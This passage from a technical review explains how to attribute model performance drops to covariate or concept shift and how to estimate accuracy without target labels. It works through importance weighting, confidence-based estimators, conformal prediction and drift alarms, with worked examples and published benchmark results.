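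Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts who has public health insurance, trained in Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average, but by 19.4 points in a group that made up half of the target data. They used SHIFT to identify demographic variables as a possible explanation. They then compared retraining the model for everyone with updating it only for that group and those variables. The table gives AUCs as percentages.

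| Model | Everyone | Group harmed by the shift | Group harmed by full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 59.0 | – |
| Retrained for everyone | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Updated for the harmed group only | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

Both repairs helped the harmed group equally. The targeted repair was better because it avoided the harm that full retraining did to another group. However, that other group was small, so its AUC of 41.8 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 25 to 59.

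### Finding the features behind a changed relation

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for the features whose relation to the outcome has changed. Their method, SGShift, keeps the source model $h$ and learns a small correction from $n$ labelled target cases:

$$\hat{\delta}=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i)+\delta^{\top}x_i,\;y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j|\delta_j|$$

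For a yes-or-no outcome, $h(x_i)$ is the logarithm of the predicted odds. The penalty $\lambda$ pushes most coefficients $\delta_j$ to exactly zero, and the features with non-zero coefficients are the possible causes of the drop. If a yes-or-no feature has a coefficient of −0.7, cases with that feature have about half the odds that the source model predicts. One version also adds an artificial copy of every feature, with the same correlations but no link of its own to the outcome, and selects a real feature only if it clearly outperforms its copy.

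Lyu and colleagues planted changes in three medical datasets and measured how well each method ranked the altered features above the others. When few features had changed, the version of SGShift with artificial copies had AUCs from 0.86 to 0.99, while the decision-tree approach of Liu and colleagues had AUCs from 0.67 to 0.76. The planted changes altered the outcome on the same scale that SGShift uses for its correction, which probably favoured SGShift. The decision tree was also built to find groups of people rather than rank features.

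On real data, SGShift recovered 90% of the lost performance in all 87 cases where an income model did worse in another state. It always needed fewer than half of the features, and in many cases fewer than 5%. A correction that uses few features can succeed even if the real change is more complicated, because one feature often stands in for others correlated with it.

Lyu and colleagues also compared Covid-19 patients from before and after the Omicron variant. The top candidate was respiratory failure, which had become less strongly linked to being in hospital. This fits medical evidence that Omicron infects the lungs less readily. But the candidates also included "insurance claims" and "primary diagnosis", which could reflect a change in record-keeping as easily as a change in the disease. In a study of lupus, the method selected six of 1,000 genes to explain why a model trained on 149 Europeans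 did worse on 107 Asians. Lyu and colleagues found some support for these genes in earlier research, but they say SGShift isn't designed to identify biological causes.

### How often concept shift is to blame

The methods for a changed relation would matter little if most drops came from a changed mix. Liu and colleagues used DISDE to measure how often each caused the drop in data on Americans' income, health insurance and changes of address, and on taxi rides and traffic accidents. Their benchmark, WhyShift, covers 169 pairs of a source and a target, usually two states. The paper's introduction attributes most of the drop to a changed relation in 80% of the pairs, but a later section gives 87.2%.

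Under the later count, the changed relation accounted for over 60% of the drop in only 70.2% of the pairs. Another 17% therefore lie between 50% and 60%, where a small estimation error could change whether concept shift appears to be the larger part. Liu and colleagues are also unclear about which pairs they counted. They describe the 169 as pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, but also as all the pairs in settings that include one with a drop of only 6.4 points. The pairs aren't independent, since they come from a handful of source populations, each compared with up to 50 targets. There is good evidence that concept shift is usually the larger part in these datasets, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

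Liu and colleagues chose seven pairs to show a range of shifts and trained 22 kinds of model on each, with 200 settings per kind. The last column gives the $R^2$ of a straight line fitted to the models' source and target accuracies.

| Shift | Drop in accuracy | Share due to changed relation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
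| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The accuracy-on-the-line pattern held fairly well for the two shifts that mostly changed the mix and poorly for the other five. Among those five, the taxi data had the largest share of concept shift but also the best linear fit. With so few pairs, the table supports only a rough division between the two kinds of shift.

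This may not apply to other kinds of data. Liu and colleagues expect less concept shift in images, and the evidence from the Camelyon17 dataset is consistent with that. When Zhang and colleagues moved tumour classifiers between the dataset's five hospitals, their method attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images.

### From an attribution to a remedy

Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) note in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that a changed mechanism, a change in some unrecorded cause or a change in who gets into the data can all produce the same shift in $P(Y\mid X)$, though each needs a different response. They describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The inputs there have a different distribution, so the investigators reweight the data, with little effect. The investigators eventually notice that the two hospitals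 use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

In a real case of this kind, Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions from a university hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients, and its accuracy fell by 6.1 points. SHIFT found that the number of emergency visits had changed both in its distribution and in its relation to the outcome. They suspected that the variable meant something different at each hospital, and found that the two hospitals' data systems extracted it differently. After they corrected this fault, which retraining might have hidden without fixing, the test no longer found significant harm from the change in distribution.

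An attribution can also lead to a harmful remedy. If doctors act on a model's alerts and prevent many of the deteriorations it predicts, any of these methods would report concept shift. The usual response is to retrain the model, which could make it stop flagging the patients it helps.

An attribution also does not explain why a model was vulnerable. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) trained classifiers to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They added an extra input, comparable to a background colour, that usually matched the right answer in training and always contradicted it in the test. The digit alone still determined the answer, so this was a change in the mix, and a model that ignored the extra input would have lost no accuracy. Yet test accuracy fell steadily as they made the extra input more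 reliable in training.

Nagarajan and colleagues trace the problem to training. Few cases contradict the misleading input, and a classifier can rely less on the digit when fitting these exceptions than it would have to if it were fitting all the cases. The classifier also starts relying on the misleading input early in training, and this reliance fades very slowly. A developer who knows this can collect more of the exceptions or change the training method.

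### Overlap and labels

Recording more variables can turn an apparent change in the relation into a change in the mix, but it also makes the two populations easier to tell apart. If the inputs include the name of the state, a classifier can separate West Virginia from Maryland perfectly, so the shared distribution is empty and, according to Cai and colleagues, DISDE is invalid. Even with some overlap, the term for the changed relation describes only the cases that overlap. In the experiment with people up to 25, that term was zero because young people's employment followed the same pattern in both datasets, and it would have been zero whatever the pattern among older people.

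Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value where the populations don't overlap. Their alternative matches source cases with target cases that are as similar as possible and compares the outcomes within each pair. This always gives a definite number, but it measures something different. Suppose one population consists of 20-year-olds and the other of 40-year-olds, and employment rises with age by the same rule in both. The two people in each pair then have different chances of employment, so the measure indicates a concept shift even though the rule is the same.

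DISDE also compares only two populations at a time and requires a loss that is an average over individual cases. An analyst therefore cannot use it directly to break down a drop in worst-group accuracy, or in the AUC, which compares pairs of cases.

All of these methods also need outcomes from the target. With 250 labelled target cases and an error rate of 22.5%, even the estimate of total error has a standard error of 2.6 points, about as large as either mix term in the two-group example.

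## Judging performance before the new labels arrive

Outcomes from the target can take years to arrive. A bank that grants five-year loans today will not know until much later how many borrowers repay. Until then, it has its old records, with outcomes, and the new applicants' inputs. Several methods use these data to estimate accuracy on the target, but each depends on an assumption about how the source and target are related.

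### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Two targets can have exactly the same inputs and opposite outcomes, so that a model that is 90% accurate on one is 10% accurate on the other. Any method that uses only the inputs gives the same estimate for both targets and is badly wrong about at least one. Less extreme pairs cause the same problem. In the two-group example, half of the target cases are easy whether the model's error on the target is 17.5% or 22.5%.

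Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this. Even if we know the whole source distribution and the whole distribution of target inputs, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if some further assumption determines $Q(Y\mid X)$ uniquely. Knowing $Q(Y\mid X)$ would also let us build the best possible predictor for the target, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that predictor.

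Covariate shift and label shift are each strong enough assumptions to estimate a model's error without new labels, but they can give different estimates from the same data. In the cough example, both fit the rise in coughing from 10.1% of patients in August to 13.5% in January. A model that diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient coughs has an error rate of 10.0% in August. Its January error rate is 10.5% under label shift and 13.4% under covariate shift. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right in both situations.

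### Importance weighting

Cross-validation averages the results of several holdout tests on source data. In *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, Xu and Tibshirani (2022) point out that this gives a biased estimate of the error on the target and can lead people to choose the wrong model for the target.

Importance weighting removes this bias if the shift is a covariate shift. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be how often inputs $x$ occur in the source and the target. Then

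$$R_Q(f)=\sum_x q(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

with $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$. The sum starts with $P(y\mid x)$ where $Q(y\mid x)$ belongs, which is the covariate shift assumption. Dividing by $p(x)$ also requires that every kind of case in the target occurs in the source. The evaluator then averages the loss over source cases as usual, but counts each case $w(x)$ times.

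In the two-group example, easy cases get a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and hard ones $0.5/0.2=2.5$. Among 1,000 source cases, the model makes 40 errors on the 800 easy ones and 60 on the 200 hard ones, so the estimate for the target is

$$\frac{40\times 0.625+60\times 2.5}{1000}=17.5\%$$

The weighted estimate is correct if only the mix of cases has changed. If the error on easy cases has also risen to 15%, the true error is 22.5%, but the estimate is still 17.5%.

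Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a popular rule of thumb for how many unweighted cases would carry as much information:

$$\hat{n}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

The effective sample size of the 1,000 source cases is 640, and it would be only about 246 if 90% of the target were hard. The rule depends only on the weights, so it slightly overstates the effective sample size here, where most of the errors fall on the heavily weighted cases. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, compared with 1.5 for 640 labelled target cases.

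When there are many inputs, people estimate the weights by training a classifier to predict whether a case is from the source or the target, as DISDE does. If the two samples are the same size, a case's weight is the classifier's odds that it is from the target. An easy case with a 38% probability of being from the target has a weight of about 0.625.

Under label shift, the weights are $Q(y)/P(y)$ instead. The evaluator doesn't know how common the outcome is in the target but can sometimes infer it. Suppose 13.5% of January's patients cough, and that, as before, 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of other patients do. If a share $\pi$ of January's patients have pneumonia, then $0.8\pi+0.1(1-\pi)=0.135$, so $\pi=5\%$. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) extends this approach to targets in which the outcome and a few inputs change together.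 It assumes that the remaining inputs keep their old distribution given the outcome and those few inputs, and the data determine a unique answer only under further conditions.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A simpler approach uses the model's confidence. If a model gives 90% confidence to 60 answers and 70% to another 40, and it is calibrated on these cases, about $54+28=82$ of the 100 answers will be right. The average confidence therefore estimates accuracy without labels, but only if the model is calibrated on the target data, and calibration often fails under shift.

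Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, first recalibrate the confidence for the target. Their method, PAPE, estimates importance weights with a classifier. It then uses the weighted source cases to learn $c(s)$, the share of answers with confidence $s$ that are right. For accuracy, the estimate is the average of $c(s_j)$ over the $n$ target cases:

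$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}c(s_j)$$

Suppose the model in the two-group example states 90% confidence on every case. It is calibrated on the source, where it is right 90% of the time, but its average confidence also predicts 90% accuracy on the target. PAPE weights the source cases to match the target mix, which lowers the share of right answers at that confidence to $0.5\times 95\%+0.5\times 70\%=82.5\%$. This estimate is correct if only the mix has changed. PAPE relies on the same two assumptions as importance weighting, so it would also miss the higher error on easy cases.

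Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on American census data from 2015 to 2018, with five prediction tasks and five types of model. They trained each model on one state's data from 2015, fitted the estimators on data from 2016, and estimated accuracy on later batches of 2,000 people. They measured how far each estimate was from the true accuracy in standard errors, or how much accuracy varies by chance between batches of this size.

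| Estimate of accuracy | Average distance from the truth (standard errors) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is the same as in 2016 | 1.62 |
| Confidence, recalibrated without weights | 1.08 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 |
| PAPE | 0.97 |

Even a perfect estimate of the expected accuracy would be off by about 0.8, because the batches vary by chance. PAPE's result is therefore close to the best possible here, though simpler methods are not far behind. The test may have been easy, because each model stayed in its own state and the time gap was only a year or two. In the census data that Liu and colleagues studied, a change in the relation between inputs and labels explained most of the typical performance drop between states, and such a change would violate PAPE's main assumption.

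In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that plain average confidence beat more complex estimators in many simulated covariate shifts, though the best estimator depended heavily on the case.

### Thresholds and agreement between models

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which doesn't need calibrated probabilities. ATC finds the confidence threshold $t$ at which the share of source cases below $t$ equals the source error rate. The estimated target error is the share of target cases below $t$. For example, if a model errs on 10% of source cases, and 10% of source cases have confidence below 0.6, then $t$ is 0.6. If 22% of target cases fall below 0.6, the estimated target error is 22%. The method assumes that the right threshold is the same for the source and the target.

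Another method trains the same kind of network twice with different random starting weights and estimates the error rate as the share of target cases on which the two disagree. To see why this can work, suppose that on a certain kind of photograph, 80% of such networks would answer "cat" and 20% "dog", and that 80% of these photographs do show cats. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability $0.8\times 0.2+0.2\times 0.8=32\%$, and two of them disagree with the same probability. The two figures match only if the networks' votes are calibrated on the target. If all the networks make the same mistakes, they agree and the estimated error is zero.

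The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy in tests by Garg and colleagues, who first recalibrated the models on source data by temperature scaling. "New kinds" means the target data contained familiar classes, but with kinds of object or animal that were absent from the training data.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
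| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method throughout, but its 18-point error where the target contained things the model had never seen is too large for most decisions. Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple model with one reliable and one spurious feature, and showed that ATC estimates its accuracy correctly if only the strength of the spurious link changes, but overestimates it if the reliable feature also takes a narrower range of values in the target. In the census tests by Białek and colleagues, ATC was off by 1.58 standard errors, hardly better than assuming that nothing had changed.

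An evaluator can also use agreement with a larger collection of models when accuracy on the line holds, meaning that the models' target accuracy is linearly related to their source accuracy. Agreement between pairs of these models on the target then often has nearly the same linear relationship to their agreement on the source. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the evaluator can fit that line and use it to estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

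### What ODP-Bench found

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten label-free methods in *ODP-Bench*, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets. For each test set, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and they called a method effective if the correlation was above 0.7. The table shows results for three of the methods on some of the test sets. "Difference of confidence" is the change in average confidence between source and target.

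| Test set | ATC | Difference of confidence | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic corruptions | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Recreated ImageNet | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Small ImageNet with synthetic corruptions | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0 |
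| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods work on synthetic corruptions, which most earlier studies used, but generally fail on natural shifts. Their results are more mixed, since only two methods were effective on the small corrupted ImageNet, while nine were effective on NICO++, whose shifts are natural. For NICO++, they suggest that changing the background mostly changes the inputs and not how they relate to the label. The negative result for agreement on Camelyon17 is unsurprising because accuracy on the line fails there too.

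Accuracy was hardest to estimate on subgroups. In CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, nearly all the blond people in the training data are women, and models tend to be confident that blond men are not blond. A method that relies on confidence will then overestimate accuracy on blond men. The methods worked about as well as usual when Yu and colleagues tested them on each class of another dataset separately, where there was no strong spurious correlation. Small test sets could explain some of the methods' weak correlations with accuracy, as there were only 180 photographs of blond men. They can't explain the strongly negative correlations, such as another method's −0.92 on the same photographs.

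A rank correlation also doesn't show whether an estimate is close to the truth. A method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 15 points still has a perfect rank correlation.

### The suitability filter

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) turns label-free estimates into a decision about whether to use a model. The user chooses a margin $m$, the largest acceptable drop in accuracy. The filter trains a small model on labelled source data to estimate the probability that each prediction is right, using signals such as the highest class probability and the gap between the top two classes. It averages these estimates over the test data and over the new data, then tests the hypothesis that accuracy is more than $m$ lower on the new data than on the test data. If it rejects this hypothesis, it returns "suitable". Otherwise, it returns "inconclusive".

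Suppose the margin is 3 points and the estimated accuracies are 90% on the test data and 88% on the new data. With a standard error of 0.5 points, the p-value is about 0.02 and the result is "suitable". With a standard error of 1 point, the p-value is about 0.16 and the result is "inconclusive". A shortage of data therefore can't make a model seem acceptable, whereas it could in ForecastBench's tests for parity.

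The guarantee on the rate of false approvals holds only if the estimated probabilities are calibrated on the target. In the two-group example with a margin of 8 points, the estimated accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%, which is within the margin, so with enough data the filter returns "suitable". If the error on easy cases has also risen, the true accuracy is 77.5%, which is outside the margin, and more unlabelled data would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

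As a remedy, Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample from the target and adjusting the margin:

$$m'=m+\Delta_{\text{test}}-\Delta_{\text{user}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the estimated accuracy minus the true one. Here $\Delta_{\text{user}}$ is 5 points and $\Delta_{\text{test}}$ is zero, so the margin shrinks to 3 and the filter no longer approves the model. But with 250 labelled cases, the correction could easily be off by two points or more.

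Pouget and colleagues did not use this correction in their own experiments. On satellite images, with a margin of zero, the filter never approved a model whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, and it approved the model over 80% of the time when accuracy had risen by more than 3 points. The nearly 29,000 experiments behind these results reuse 46 batches of new images and three trained models in different combinations, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The filter doesn't cover label shift, and it measures only average accuracy.

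### Guarantees for the worst case

Instead of estimating the error on one target, researchers can look for a limit that holds for every target in some set. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be a set of distributions that contains the source and others near it. The worst-case error over that set is

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(f)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}R_Q(f)$$

where the supremum is the highest error that any distribution in the set can produce or come arbitrarily close to. The guarantee assumes only that the true target belongs to $\mathcal{U}$. Its usefulness therefore depends on how people choose the set.

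One common choice is the set of all distributions within some total variation distance of the source. Total variation distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. A model error is one such event, so the error rate can rise by at most that distance. For the two-group model, which has a 10% error rate on the source, different sets give very different limits.

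| Set of possible targets | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| 50% to 80% easy cases, same error within each group | 17.5% |
| Any mix, same error within each group | 30% |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.335 | 43.5% |
| Any distribution | 100% |

The target with both changes has an error of 22.5%, which exceeds the 17.5% limit because the error on easy cases rose. It is below the 30% limit, but it would have exceeded that too if the error on easy cases had risen far enough. The target is exactly 0.335 from the source, so the 43.5% limit applies to it, although that limit is almost twice the actual error. Nobody could have chosen that distance from unlabelled data, because it depends partly on the outcomes.

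Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to minimise the worst-case error over a set of possible target distributions. Yu and colleagues describe it as over-pessimistic, since it reduces accuracy on likely targets to protect against ones that may never occur. A narrower set reduces this loss of accuracy but is more likely to exclude the real target.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about a range of answers. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it from the 1990s onwards. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a fast version for a numerical outcome:

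1. Train a model $f$ and set aside $n$ other cases with known outcomes.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error, $|y_i-f(x_i)|$, on each of these cases.
3. Sort the errors and let $\hat{q}$ be the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 99 cases and $\alpha=0.1$, this is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new case, return the interval $f(x)\pm\hat{q}$.

The interval's coverage, the probability that it contains the true outcome, is then at least $1-\alpha$. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is among the 90 smallest is at least 90%. This guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, though a bad model will produce very wide intervals.

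The coverage is an average over all cases. Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, and its error is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 hours on easy cases and from 0 to 30 hours on hard ones. If 80% of cases are easy and there is plenty of data, the 90% interval is ±15 hours. It contains the true length of stay for every easy case but only half of the hard ones.

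Shift breaks the guarantee because the new case's error is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. If only half of the target's cases are easy, the coverage of the ±15-hour interval falls to $0.5\times 100\%+0.5\times 50\%=75\%$. Coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0.30 here, so the worst-case guarantee is only 60%. *C-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar gap for a language model calibrated on school maths problems, whose coverage stayed above the worst-case guarantee on every other test, including hard science questions.

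Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee under covariate shift by weighting each of the $n$ errors by its importance weight. In the hospital example, hard cases then make up half of the total weight, and the interval widens to ±24 hours. This interval covers every easy case and 80% of the hard ones, so overall coverage is 90%. But if the errors on easy cases have also grown and are now spread evenly between 0 and 40 hours, the interval covers 60% of the easy cases and overall coverage falls to 70%.

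The method also gives the new case a weight and treats its error as infinite, which protects against relying on too few cases. With only 20 source cases, 16 easy and 4 hard, the weights add up to 20. A new hard case has a weight of 2.5, which is 11% of the new total of 22.5. The known errors then make up less than 90% of the total weight, so the method returns an infinitely wide interval.

To test the method, Tibshirani and colleagues used 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections and resampled the test cases to create a covariate shift. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, although coverage varied more between trials because the effective sample was smaller. The researchers knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal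 Prediction* (2024) shows that weights based on the outcomes restore coverage under label shift.

For data that drift gradually in an unknown way, *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes a version of conformal prediction that gives recent cases more weight. Its coverage is only approximately right, and the possible shortfall depends on how fast the data drift. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on the model's predictions for target images as if they were true labels. They assume a limit on how much the images of each class have changed. Their method recovered some of the lost coverage but returned larger sets of possible labels.

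### Drift alarms

Many organisations monitor only whether the inputs have changed. A drift alarm compares recent inputs with old ones and signals when the difference is too large to be chance. For the two-group model, with 80% easy cases and an error of 10% on the source, such an alarm could signal a change that does not raise the error, or miss one that does.

| Change | Do the inputs change? | New error |
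|---|---|---|
| Easy cases rise to 95% | Yes | 6.25% |
| Easy cases fall to 50% | Yes | 17.5% |
| Error on easy cases rises to 15%, same mix | No | 18% |

The improvement would trigger the alarm, but the largest deterioration, which is a concept shift, would not. Large samples also make alarms about harmless shifts more common. With 100,000 cases in each period, a fall in the share of easy cases from 80% to 79.5% is statistically significant, but it raises the error by only about an eighth of a percentage point.

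Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explanation Shift* that a change in an input the model ignores can also set off an alarm. They also show that checking one input at a time can miss a real change. In a simulation where the outcome depended on the product of two inputs, the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2 while each input's own distribution stayed the same. With 50,000 cases from each period, tests on the separate inputs detected no change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). Comparing how much each input contributed to the model's predictions revealed the change clearly. This method also ignores inputs that the model doesn't use, but it can't detect a pure concept shift because it has no access to outcomes.

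The same confusion affects methods that screen individual cases. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that researchers who want to catch a classifier's mistakes often test whether their methods catch unusual images. These are different tasks, because a classifier may correctly label an ape of an unfamiliar species and get an ordinary photograph wrong. Jaeger and colleagues compared methods by the error rate among the cases left after the least certain ones go to a person for review. Across many kinds of shift, the simplest method, using the classifier's highest class probability, performed best overall.

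*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) tested drift alarms on eight supply-chain tasks during the Covid-19 pandemic. The models' training data ended before February 2020, and the test data began after July. Conformal prediction's coverage fell by 77.1 points when predicting an order's payment terms but by only 0.1 when predicting the sales office. Standard drift detectors signalled a shift for all eight tasks, but the size of the signal barely correlated with the loss of coverage (at most 0.19).

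The loss was more strongly correlated (0.83) with how much a model relied on its single most important feature, which people can measure before deployment. That is plausible, since a model that depends on one feature is vulnerable if that feature changes. But Lee tried five measures of this reliance across the eight tasks, and only one correlated significantly with the loss. The correlation was also much weaker for random forests and neural networks (0.30 and 0.43), and the sales-office model relied heavily on one feature without losing coverage.

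When an organisation can obtain some outcomes with extra effort, a small labelled sample can reveal a rise in error that a drift alarm misses. If it checks the outcomes of 250 random recent cases, a one-sided test at the 5% level will detect a rise in error from 10% to 18% about 98% of the time, whether or not the inputs have changed.
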